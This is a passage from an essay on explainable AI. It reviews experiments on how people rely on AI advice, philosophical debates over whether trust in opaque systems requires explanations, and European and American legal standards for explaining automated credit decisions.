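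Muting decisions depended mostly on how accurate an AI had recently been. One team muted an AI after it identified a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat as Willy Wonka, with 90 percent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But only 9 percent of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73 percent came too late.

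When the players could inspect the advice, the results were much better:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The players' final answers were more accurate than even a perfect choice between the two AIs' answers would have been. Players abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 percent of opportunities and failed to adopt an AI's right answer in 3.9 percent. Agreement with an AI was a good guide on average, but when one AI agreed with a mistake the players had already made, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time.

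When teams revised an answer, they cited an explanation as the reason in only 4 percent of cases, by the researchers' count. They cited agreement between the AIs in 55 percent and their own knowledge in 35 percent. When players and AIs disagreed, confidence scores did little better than chance at identifying the right answer. So the result from the beer reviews, where confidence was as useful as an explanation, does not hold in every setting. A confidence score helps only if it is calibrated, and people comparing two AIs also need a score of 90 percent to mean the same thing for both.

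One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI that reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen. In this case, an explanation made the error easy to detect, while the confidence score was higher for the wrong answer.

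Gor and colleagues also found that players abandoned wrong answers 12 percent more often when an explanation cited specific clues in the question. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. These are correlations, and the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the study cannot show how much the explanations contributed to the teams' success.

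### Combining the studies

Atf and Lewis observe that in many studies, explanations left users' trust unchanged or even reduced it. Their later meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The two findings are compatible, because an average can be positive even when many individual results are null or negative. But the correlation is little evidence for the hypothesis about reliance, because explanations that raised trust in bad models would also strengthen it.

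The results for joint accuracy are less favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The trivia teams were therefore unusual in beating their AIs.

Trust, reliance and accuracy can also diverge within one study. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants calibrated their trust in a planning aid successfully but performed worse, possibly because its wrong answers influenced their own estimates even when they did not think it was reliable. Of several kinds of explanation, they best understood and most trusted a simple written one.

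### Artificial tasks, low stakes and lay participants

Results from pricing flats for a fixed fee of $2.50 may not apply to decisions such as who gets a loan. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, participants with nothing to lose are not trusting the model at all. In the maze studies, paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance, so people with real responsibilities may read explanations more carefully than these experiments suggest.

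However, checking is also harder at work, where an officer with forty files to finish by evening has less time for each explanation than a participant with five minutes for each claim about windmills. Errors are also rarer outside the laboratory. The fact-checking model was wrong half the time, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious, while an officer may go for days without seeing a bad recommendation. In the inequality for checking, higher stakes increase L, but a lower estimate of p can cancel the effect. It is uncertain whether real officers overrely more or less than experimental participants, and the answer probably varies between workplaces.

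Expertise also affects how people rely on advice. The trivia players knew enough to recognise a good clue and handled advice well overall. But the strongest teams were especially prone to keeping a wrong answer after an AI had confirmed it, and skill at trivia did not predict skill at using AI. Trivia players are also a poor substitute for doctors or judges. They learn the right answer within minutes and play again, whereas a bank may wait a year to learn that a borrower has defaulted.

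Another objection is that researchers have mostly tested bad explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Robert Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most of their explanations were shallow. Few systems let users interact with an explanation and adapt it, although this contributed most to understanding. The objection is fair, and the results with mazes and periodic tables show that some explanations help. But it also implies that explaining a decision is not enough, because the benefit depends on whether a particular reader can use the explanation to find a mistake with reasonable effort.

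In nearly all of these experiments, participants act as operators who can accept or reject advice. A refused applicant has no such choice, but may be much better able to spot certain errors. If a bank explains a refusal by stating that debt payments take 45 percent of the applicant's income, and the true figure is 30 percent, the applicant can see the mistake at once, whereas the loan officer would have to ask for the documents.

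## Whether warranted trust requires an explanation

A loan officer who tracks how often a model's forecasts are correct, and trusts the model less when its accuracy falls, has warranted trust by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. The officer can do this without an explanation of any score. Anyone who holds that warranted trust requires explanations therefore has to say what this officer is missing.

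### Acting on someone's behalf

Suppose an investor who is strongly committed to fighting climate change gives money to a broker. The broker knows about this commitment but earns a good return by investing in coal power plants. The broker has been competent and has stolen nothing. But as von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), the investor could still be justified in feeling betrayed. The argument about AI can be set out in five steps:

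1. Trust is fitting only if the truster has good reason to believe that the other party is competent and will act on the truster's behalf.
2. Acting on someone's behalf includes respecting their values, so it matters how and why the other party does the task as well as whether it succeeds.
3. Nobody can have good reason to believe that a party will do this without some insight into how and why it acts.
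4. Deep learning systems are opaque, so people lack this insight.
5. Trust in these systems is therefore not fitting, however reliable they are.

Under this argument, trust requires only modest insight. A patient who wants to trust a doctor needs to know the doctor's reasons for a treatment but doesn't need to understand the biochemistry. Post hoc methods can provide something similar for an AI system, but mostly to experts. A patient may then trust a doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands the explanations. Von Eschenbach concludes that the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines should earn people's trust, and accepts the use of AI for high-stakes decisions within it as long as the AI is not the only decision-maker.

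The third step is the weakest. The investor could learn about the coal plants from a list of holdings, without knowing the broker's reasons. Similarly, the ProPublica journalists who reported racial bias in COMPAS did not have its formula, although von Eschenbach treats the bias as something people found once they understood the algorithm. The journalists compared defendants' scores with whether the defendants went on to reoffend, and found that the system was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white defendants.

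Explanations are harder to replace with testing when nobody has thought of the right test. Suppose a loan model lowers the scores of people who have paid for debt advice. A bank could detect this by running the model with and without such payments, but it would have no reason to do so until an explanation listed the payments among the factors in a refusal.

### An exchange about opaque systems

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a debate on whether people can appropriately trust systems that nobody can explain. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that the kinds of trust appropriate for AI do not require explanations, although some kinds that are not appropriate for AI plausibly do.

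Baron explains the distinction in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect the friend to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. That trust is reasonable only if you understand something about why your friend acts. The same would be true of trusting an AI system in this way, but present systems do not have minds capable of goodwill, so people should not trust them like this.

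More moderate kinds of trust include Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and what Baron calls discretionary authority, which resembles giving someone power of attorney. A person who gives a system this authority expects it to work as its makers have said it should. A good track record is enough to warrant these kinds of trust. Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and learns over time that it is excellent at suggesting recipes they like. It seems fine to rely on the device even if explaining it is impossible in principle. An explanation would make it easier to rely on the device but isn't strictly necessary.

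Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that the opacity of these systems makes them inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025) then argued in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

Opacity alone does not seem to disqualify a system from being trusted, because human experts are partly opaque too and people may still trust them. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes this point against Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that trust in scientists has a rational basis only if someone can describe, on request, the criteria behind their classifications. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in the scan, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. But she cannot observe the brain processes that led to her diagnosis, and an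 irrelevant feature of the scan may have influenced her without her knowledge. Peters argues that if this ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist.

However, the neuroradiologist offers more than a track record, because she also points to the plaques. Peters does not claim that reliability is enough either, and requires developers to supply both an accurate model and sufficiently faithful post hoc explanations. The comparison with human experts is therefore a reason not to demand complete transparency, but it does not settle whether trust needs a partial explanation.

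The alien device's owner also has better evidence of its reliability than most users of automated decision systems could have. The owner can judge every recipe at dinner, and a bad one does little harm. A bank learns about defaults late and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Baron's conclusion applies to a loan model only to the extent that the bank has similarly good evidence.

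Baron also treats the unquestioning attitude as partly a choice, which people may make because constant doubt would stop them from using what they trust. The attitude may be practical for that reason, but this does not warrant it, because an officer who stops questioning the model to get through the day's files would do the same with a worse model.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People are justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them because their eyesight is reliable, even if they know nothing about optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2018), and Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. On this account, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if the system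 produces trustworthy results most of the time.

People need evidence of that reliability, and *Grounds for trust* sets out four sources of it. A bank could apply them to a loan model as follows:

| Reliability indicator | Evidence about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The software computes what its design specifies, and its forecasts match the repayments of borrowers who were not in the training data |
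| Robustness analysis | Small changes to the data or the settings do not lead to very different decisions |
| History of successes and failures | Models of this type have forecast defaults well at other banks, or banks have had to withdraw them |
| Expert knowledge | Credit analysts and statisticians judge that the data and method suit the task |

None of this evidence requires anyone to follow the calculation of a particular score. But experts can hardly judge whether the method suits the task unless someone tells them how the developer built the model, so the theory still requires some explanation. Durán and Jongsma themselves seem undecided. Ferrario and Loi point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022) that Durán and Jongsma write in one place that more transparency is not always necessary, and in another that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

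Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, the generality problem. Any belief results from many processes at once, some more reliable than others. Suppose a model is right about 819 of 900 salaried applicants and 61 of 100 self-employed ones, which makes it right 88 percent of the time overall. When it refuses a self-employed applicant, the officer's belief that the applicant would default comes from a process that is 88 percent reliable if the process is "using this model", but 61 percent reliable if it is "using this model on the self-employed". The narrower figure is clearly more useful here, but the self-employed could be divided further by trade, age or region until each group contained one person and the model had no track record for that group. An explanation can help the bank decide which divisions matter, for instance by showing that the model handles irregular income badly.

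A system's past reliability may also fail to carry over to new cases. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone cannot justify a scientist in relying on a deep learning model. A bank that tested its model in years of low unemployment has little evidence about how the model will perform in a recession.

This objection also applies to transparent models. The points in SCHUFA's table come from the behaviour of past borrowers, so a recession could make them wrong too. But an analyst who reads the table can see which points to worry about. If a table awards many points for long service with one employer, the analyst can predict that those points will become less reliable when large firms start closing. The prediction requires knowledge of the economy as well as the model, and it does not replace new data, but the bank can make it before anyone defaults.

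### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that people should choose algorithms by their measured results, as Buijsman (2023) reports in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*. London added that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by choosing treatments because they had a convincing theory of why those treatments should work.

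Buijsman objects that choosing a medicine is a decision, while the medicine itself is not. A doctor who prescribes lithium may be unable to explain how the drug works but can explain the choice, because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. An algorithm that recommends a diagnosis helps to make the choice, and people normally expect reasons for choices. London can answer that a doctor who follows a well-tested algorithm has the same kind of reason, since the algorithm has been right about similar patients.

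The comparison with lithium works better for doctors and loan officers than for the people they make decisions about. A patient takes lithium to feel better and can judge it by whether it helps. An applicant who is refused a loan gets no benefit from the model's accuracy and may want to dispute the refusal. Being told that the model is usually right doesn't help them do that.

Clinical trials also provide stronger evidence than most loan records. Researchers in a randomised trial give a drug to some patients and not to others, so they can compare the two groups. A bank that lends only to people its model approves has no comparable group. It could create one by lending to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse. A drug's composition also stays the same after the trial, whereas a bank may retrain its model every few months.

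Trust in medicines depends on institutions as well as trials. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that people trust paracetamol although researchers still do not fully understand it. They also argue that people would stop trusting medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration if they came to believe that the agency had no interest in patients' safety. Most people who trust paracetamol have never read a trial of it, so their trust is warranted only if the agency would act on bad results.

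### Running the model at will

Shen claims that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that seeing inside it is neither. Someone who can run a model can observe its output for any input, including inputs that have never occurred in practice and so would be missing from a record of past cases.

Running the model is less helpful with rare inputs. An application with 40 yes-or-no questions can be answered in about 1.1 trillion ways, and an auditor who tried a thousand every second would need about 35 years to test them all. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 random tests will miss it. An auditor who already suspects the fault can confirm it with a few runs, but running the model may not be enough to raise the suspicion. An explanation can help, as when the weights of the flat-pricing model led researchers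 to the flat with three bathrooms.

Changed conditions are a more serious problem for the claim. An auditor can enter the details of a borrower who has lost their job in a recession and see what score the model gives, but can't see whether such borrowers will repay, because the recession has not happened yet. Whether running the model is enough therefore depends on the contract. Running it is enough to test a contract to give the same score to otherwise identical men and women, but whether the model meets a contract to be 85 percent accurate next year depends partly on the economy. Inspecting the model's internals would not show whether it will meet that contract either, although it could show which economic assumptions the forecasts depend on.

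The ability to run the model also seems unnecessary in some cases. A regulator might have ten years of a bank's decisions and repayments but no access to the model. If conditions had changed several times in that time and the forecasts had stayed accurate, the regulator would have good evidence that they would stay accurate next year. A refused applicant can almost never run the model and depends on someone else's report of what it does. Shen could reply that the applicant is really trusting the person who made the report.

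A belief about a system can go out of date as conditions change. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* therefore applies reliabilism to people's credences, or degrees of belief, in the system's trustworthiness over time. A bank that compares forecasts with repayments every month will become less confident if the model deteriorates, but a bank that relies on a three-year-old test will not.

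### Explanations that make monitoring unnecessary

According to Ferrario and Loi, explanations foster trust in AI if and only if they justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and, because of that belief, lead people to monitor it less. A doctor who stops checking a system because it is easy to use does not meet this condition, because she has no justification for trusting it. A second doctor may be justified in thinking that the system is trustworthy under supervision, but she keeps supervising it. A third may have read about the system's excellent test results but stop checking only because the hospital allows no time for it, so her belief did not cause the reduction in monitoring.

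Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations do not meet this condition for doctors who use medical AI. An explanation does not make a diagnosis more accurate. It can help a doctor decide whether a suspicious output is an error, but this is a form of monitoring. Developers may use explanations to find and repair faults, but the improved accuracy is then what justifies the doctor's trust, and the doctor does not need to know how the developers achieved it.

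The argument is convincing about explanations that come with each diagnosis, but less so about those that doctors study in advance. Suppose doctors study a hundred explanations before a hospital starts to use a system, and notice that it responds to marks left by one old scanner. After confirming this with tests, they could check every result from that scanner and far fewer of the others, and would be justified in monitoring less overall. Ferrario and Loi could answer that the justification came from the tests, but without the explanations the doctors would not have known what to test.

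The condition is easier to meet when the public trusts a system and its user as a pair. If explanations help doctors catch errors, patients have less need to check the diagnoses themselves. Ferrario and Loi note the apparent paradox that to trust AI, the public must trust the people who use it not to trust it completely.

Whether a user and a system together deserve more trust than the system alone depends on how the user responds to the system's explanations. Suppose a loan model is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. If explanations lead a loan officer to correct 40 of the model's 100 errors but also to overturn 9 of its right answers, the bank gets 931 right. If the officer overturns 50 right answers instead, the bank gets 890 right, which is worse than using the model alone. The experiments on reliance found both improvements and losses, so an applicant would need to know how this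 bank's officers perform.

### Justifying the decision instead

A different proposal is to ask for a justification of the decision rather than an explanation. Babic and colleagues base this proposal on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, whether good or bad. A normative reason counts in favour of the act. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant out of personal dislike, but the applicant's debts would have made the loan unwise anyway. The dislike is the motivating reason, and the debts are a normative reason for the refusal.

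An effective explanation has to provide motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative ones. Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. They prefer to ask directly for a justification, and conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

They illustrate this with two medical models. One predicts when a patient will die. Explaining the prediction would not settle whether to tell the patient, which depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy. The other decides who receives scarce donor organs. The important question there is whether the resulting distribution is morally acceptable, and showing that it is requires moral reasons rather than a description of the model. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly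 argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more to support trust and people's ability to contest decisions than access to an algorithm's inner workings.

Babic and colleagues also describe a transparent organ-allocation algorithm that weighs legitimate factors appropriately, except that it reduces by a tenth the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. However, the example shows a weakness in asking only for a justification. Suppose the algorithm is opaque, and a driver's priority falls from 80 to 72 because of the car, so the organ goes to a patient with a priority of 75. The hospital truthfully tells the driver that the other patient had waited longer. That is a normative reason for the decision, but the driver would have received the organ without the penalty for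 the car.

The hospital could avoid this by justifying the whole rule rather than finding a reason for each outcome. But to justify the rule, it has to know that the car affects the result, so someone has to inspect or test the algorithm. A justification can remove the need for a detailed account of how the model works, but not the need to know what the model responds to.

A comparison with courts has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues observe that American appeals judges usually ask only whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made errors, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. But motives matter when there is evidence that the stated reasons had nothing to do with the outcome. If the trial judge turned out to have taken a bribe, sound reasons would not be enough to uphold the ruling.

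In a 2019 paper that Babic and colleagues draw on, Scott Robbins argued that a requirement for explainable AI would be self-defeating. People can use an explanation to judge a decision only if they know which considerations are acceptable. But then they could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down a rule. Most people can tell whether someone is driving well, for example, but could not program a car to do it.

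Explanation may also matter without being an absolute condition. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon treats making algorithms explicable as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. On this approach, a hospital might be right to use an opaque system that saves many more lives than an explainable one, but it would have to show that the benefit was large enough. Cheon thinks the duty serves the warranted trust of the people who receive decisions and the autonomy of those who make them.

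### Whether scrutiny drives out trust

People often want users of decision-support tools both to receive explanations and to trust the tools. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that these aims conflict. Explanations serve their purpose only if users examine them critically, which requires a deliberative attitude. Trust in Nguyen's sense requires an unquestioning attitude, and nobody can adopt both attitudes towards the same tool at once.

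A person can, however, examine something first and trust it later, as a climber does who inspects a rope and then climbs. This works for explanations of the whole model, which a loan officer might study during a week of training. It does not work for explanations that come with each application, because an officer who trusts the model will skip them, and one who reads them carefully does not yet trust it in Nguyen's sense. These explanations may still be useful later for tracing the cause of a malfunction.

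*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* suggests having some parties question a model while others trust it. For example, a bank officer could question the model so that applicants don't have to. But an officer who has seen a thousand correct scores may stop questioning it, and applicants would have no way of noticing. The bank could instead have a separate auditor examine a random sample of decisions, since an auditor whose whole job is to look for errors has less reason to stop.

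Whether scrutiny conflicts with trust also depends on how trust is defined. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, an officer can read every explanation and still trust the model. Scrutiny and trust are incompatible only if trust is defined by a lack of questioning or monitoring.

### Whether explanations need explanations

An explanation cannot make a system trustworthy to someone who has no reason to trust the explanation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes this point about explainable AI in general. Buijsman reports a version by Durán and Jongsma that takes the form of a regress argument. Suppose program P explains an opaque algorithm A by producing a heatmap. The user has no reason to believe that the heatmap shows how A works unless P is transparent too. If another program explains P, that program must also be transparent, and so on without end.

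Buijsman separates two worries in this argument. The first is that P might itself be opaque, but it usually isn't, because most explanation programs do not use machine learning and people can understand how they work. The second is that P's account of A might be inaccurate even if P is transparent. This worry produces a regress only if checking an explanation's accuracy always requires another explanation. Buijsman denies that it does, since a counterfactual explanation, for example, correctly identifies a change that would alter the output.

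If a bank tells an applicant that a debt ratio of 0.38 would have been enough for approval, anyone who can run the model, such as an auditor, can check this by entering 0.38 and looking at the score. They do not need to know how the explanation program found the number. Peters lists similar checks for other methods, such as masking the features that an explanation highlights to see whether the model's performance falls.

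The regress therefore stops at a test rather than another explanation. This is awkward for anyone who thinks trust always requires an explanation, because they have to trust the explanation program based on its results. A reliabilist can then ask why the same kind of evidence would not be enough to trust the loan model itself.

One answer is that the explanation program is easier to test than the loan model. An auditor can check a counterfactual in a second, but has to wait a year to check a forecast of default. So it can be reasonable to trust the explanation program because it has passed thousands of tests, and still want explanations from a loan model that has passed few. An interpretable model such as SCHUFA's table needs no separate explanation program, so the regress does not arise.

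### Explanations that run out of time

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that an explanation can fail even when the explainer and the listener are rational, honest and motivated, and communicate perfectly. In the model, the explainer tries to convey a new concept by connecting it to one the listener already has. Neither knows which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try one after another.

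In the simplest version, every concept in the explainer's mind connects to every other. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the average number of attempts needed is

N / (K + 1)

With 100 concepts, the average is 50 attempts if they share one concept, 20 if they share four and 5 if they share nineteen. The average falls steeply at first, so an additional shared concept helps most when they share very few. With four shared concepts and time for only ten attempts, the explanation fails about 65 percent of the time.

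The parties may also have good reason to stop early, because each failed attempt is evidence that they have less in common than they thought. Suppose a loan officer has no idea how many of an AI system's 100 concepts they share, and treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success, the second 1 in 3, the third 1 in 4, and so on. If understanding is worth €100 to the officer and each attempt costs €15 of their time, they should stop after five failures, because the sixth attempt has a 1 in 7 chance of success and an expected benefit of only about €14. Yet they should still expect to share about 13 of the 94 untried concepts, any one of which would have made the explanation work.

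The calculation assumes that the explainer tries concepts blindly. Real explanations should often succeed sooner, because a good teacher starts with what the listener probably knows, and a conversational assistant can ask the listener directly. But real listeners reject long explanations and misunderstand short ones, and the model allows for neither.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust AI instead of understanding it. They consider trust a poor substitute, because people who merely trust a result cannot adapt it or pass it on properly. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, and that people who accept these may ask for fewer explanations later.

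The paper's title overstates its result. A bank that cannot get an explanation does not have to trust the model, since the bank can test it further or use a simpler one. An officer who gives up after five attempts has learned that the explanation is hard to get, but nothing about how well the model forecasts defaults.

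## How laws and technical standards define an adequate explanation

A law can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which a driver either exceeds or does not. It can also set a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, which requires someone to judge what was reasonable on that road in that weather. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in timing, because lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas courts decide what a standard required afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is most worthwhile when the same situation recurs often.

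Credit law contains some rules about explanation, as one would expect, because banks refuse loans every day for much the same reasons. But most of the words that determine whether an explanation is adequate, such as "meaningful", "clear" and "sufficiently transparent", express standards. These standards are written down and apply to many systems, but someone must use judgement to decide whether an explanation meets them.

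### "Meaningful information" in European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The right covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It can also apply to companies that only supply a score. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

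Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had sent CK nothing more.

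CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert listed four items: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. The list was close to a rule, because an inspector could have checked whether the company had provided each item.

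The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, but it did not adopt the list. It reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. They cannot do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian judges could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

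Under the ruling, a bank that sends a refused applicant only a neural network's weights has not explained its decision. The ruling is less clear about what counts as an adequate explanation. SCHUFA's table of points is also a formula, but a judge would probably not call it complex, because consumers can add up twelve numbers. The ruling also requires explanations to be true to the procedure and concise, but it does not establish which matters more when a model has 200 inputs and a short letter would leave out the ones that decided the case.

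The Austrian judges had worried that the right would be useless if companies could send false information undetected. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this worry only in part, because it did not require companies to give people the means to check an explanation for themselves. CK can, however, check her own data under a separate right of access, and the company has to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it sent her. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore cannot keep a law that generally denies access when it would reveal trade secrets.

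### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires such a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the Act's term for operators, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Alongside this general standard, it lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in tests and any foreseeable circumstances that might reduce that accuracy.

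An inspector can check whether the instructions include these items. The supplier has to describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". In Lee and See's terms, the unconditional items mostly concern performance and purpose, while much of the information about process is conditional.

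It is therefore debatable whether Article 13 requires explanations at all. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examined a draft with similar wording and concluded that it arguably did not require them, because a system's operation can be transparent enough to interpret without an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* advises engineers that explanation techniques help to meet the article's requirements. Both can be right, since a technique can help to meet a requirement without being mandatory. The Act's preamble calls for somewhat more than a track record. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to understand how a system works as well as its strengths and limitations.

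The European Commission's *Article 86* gives decision subjects a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so it matters most when a human makes the decision after considering the system's output, a case that the GDPR may not cover. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This would give "meaningful" the same purpose that the Court of Justice gave it in the GDPR.

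As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards meant to help suppliers comply were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them.

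The regulation's wording makes it less clear whether Article 86 already covers credit models. The article belongs to a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that define high-risk systems do not apply to credit models until December 2027. A bank could argue that its model is not yet legally high-risk, so nobody can claim an explanation of its decisions under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose which chapters to postpone and did not postpone this right.

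Operators of high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date will be exempt from the Act, apart from its bans, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 might never owe an explanation under Article 86, unless a court decides that retraining the model every few months counts as a significant change in its design.

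### Principal reasons in American credit law

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender's reasons for refusing credit "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". The lender may not simply cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. Anyone can check whether a letter breaks this rule, but "principal" is a standard that requires someone to judge how much a factor must contribute before it counts.

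The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, clarifies this duty in official comments. *Comment for 1002.9* advises that disclosing more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful", though it does not set a number. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If a credit model marked someone down for the age of their car, the lender has to disclose this even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

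However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The SCHUFA customer who asked what their flat had to do with their finances would learn even less from such a letter than from SCHUFA's table.

The comments remained in place in August 2026, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its other guidance. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against picking reasons from its sample forms that did not match the real ones. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using such documents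 in court. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because the comments require lenders to describe the factors behind a refusal accurately, which they cannot do without identifying those factors.

### Technical documents

Technical bodies could be more exact than legislators, but most have also written standards in the legal sense, which require judgment to apply to each case. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by an expert group advising the European Commission, recommend that people be able to demand a "suitable" explanation when a system significantly affects their lives. The explanation should be timely and fit the recipient's expertise. Where a black box makes this impossible, the guidelines suggest other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can follow. In the group's view, how much explanation a system needs depends on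 the context and on how serious an error would be.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They are:

- Explanation: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Meaningful: the intended users can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
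- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

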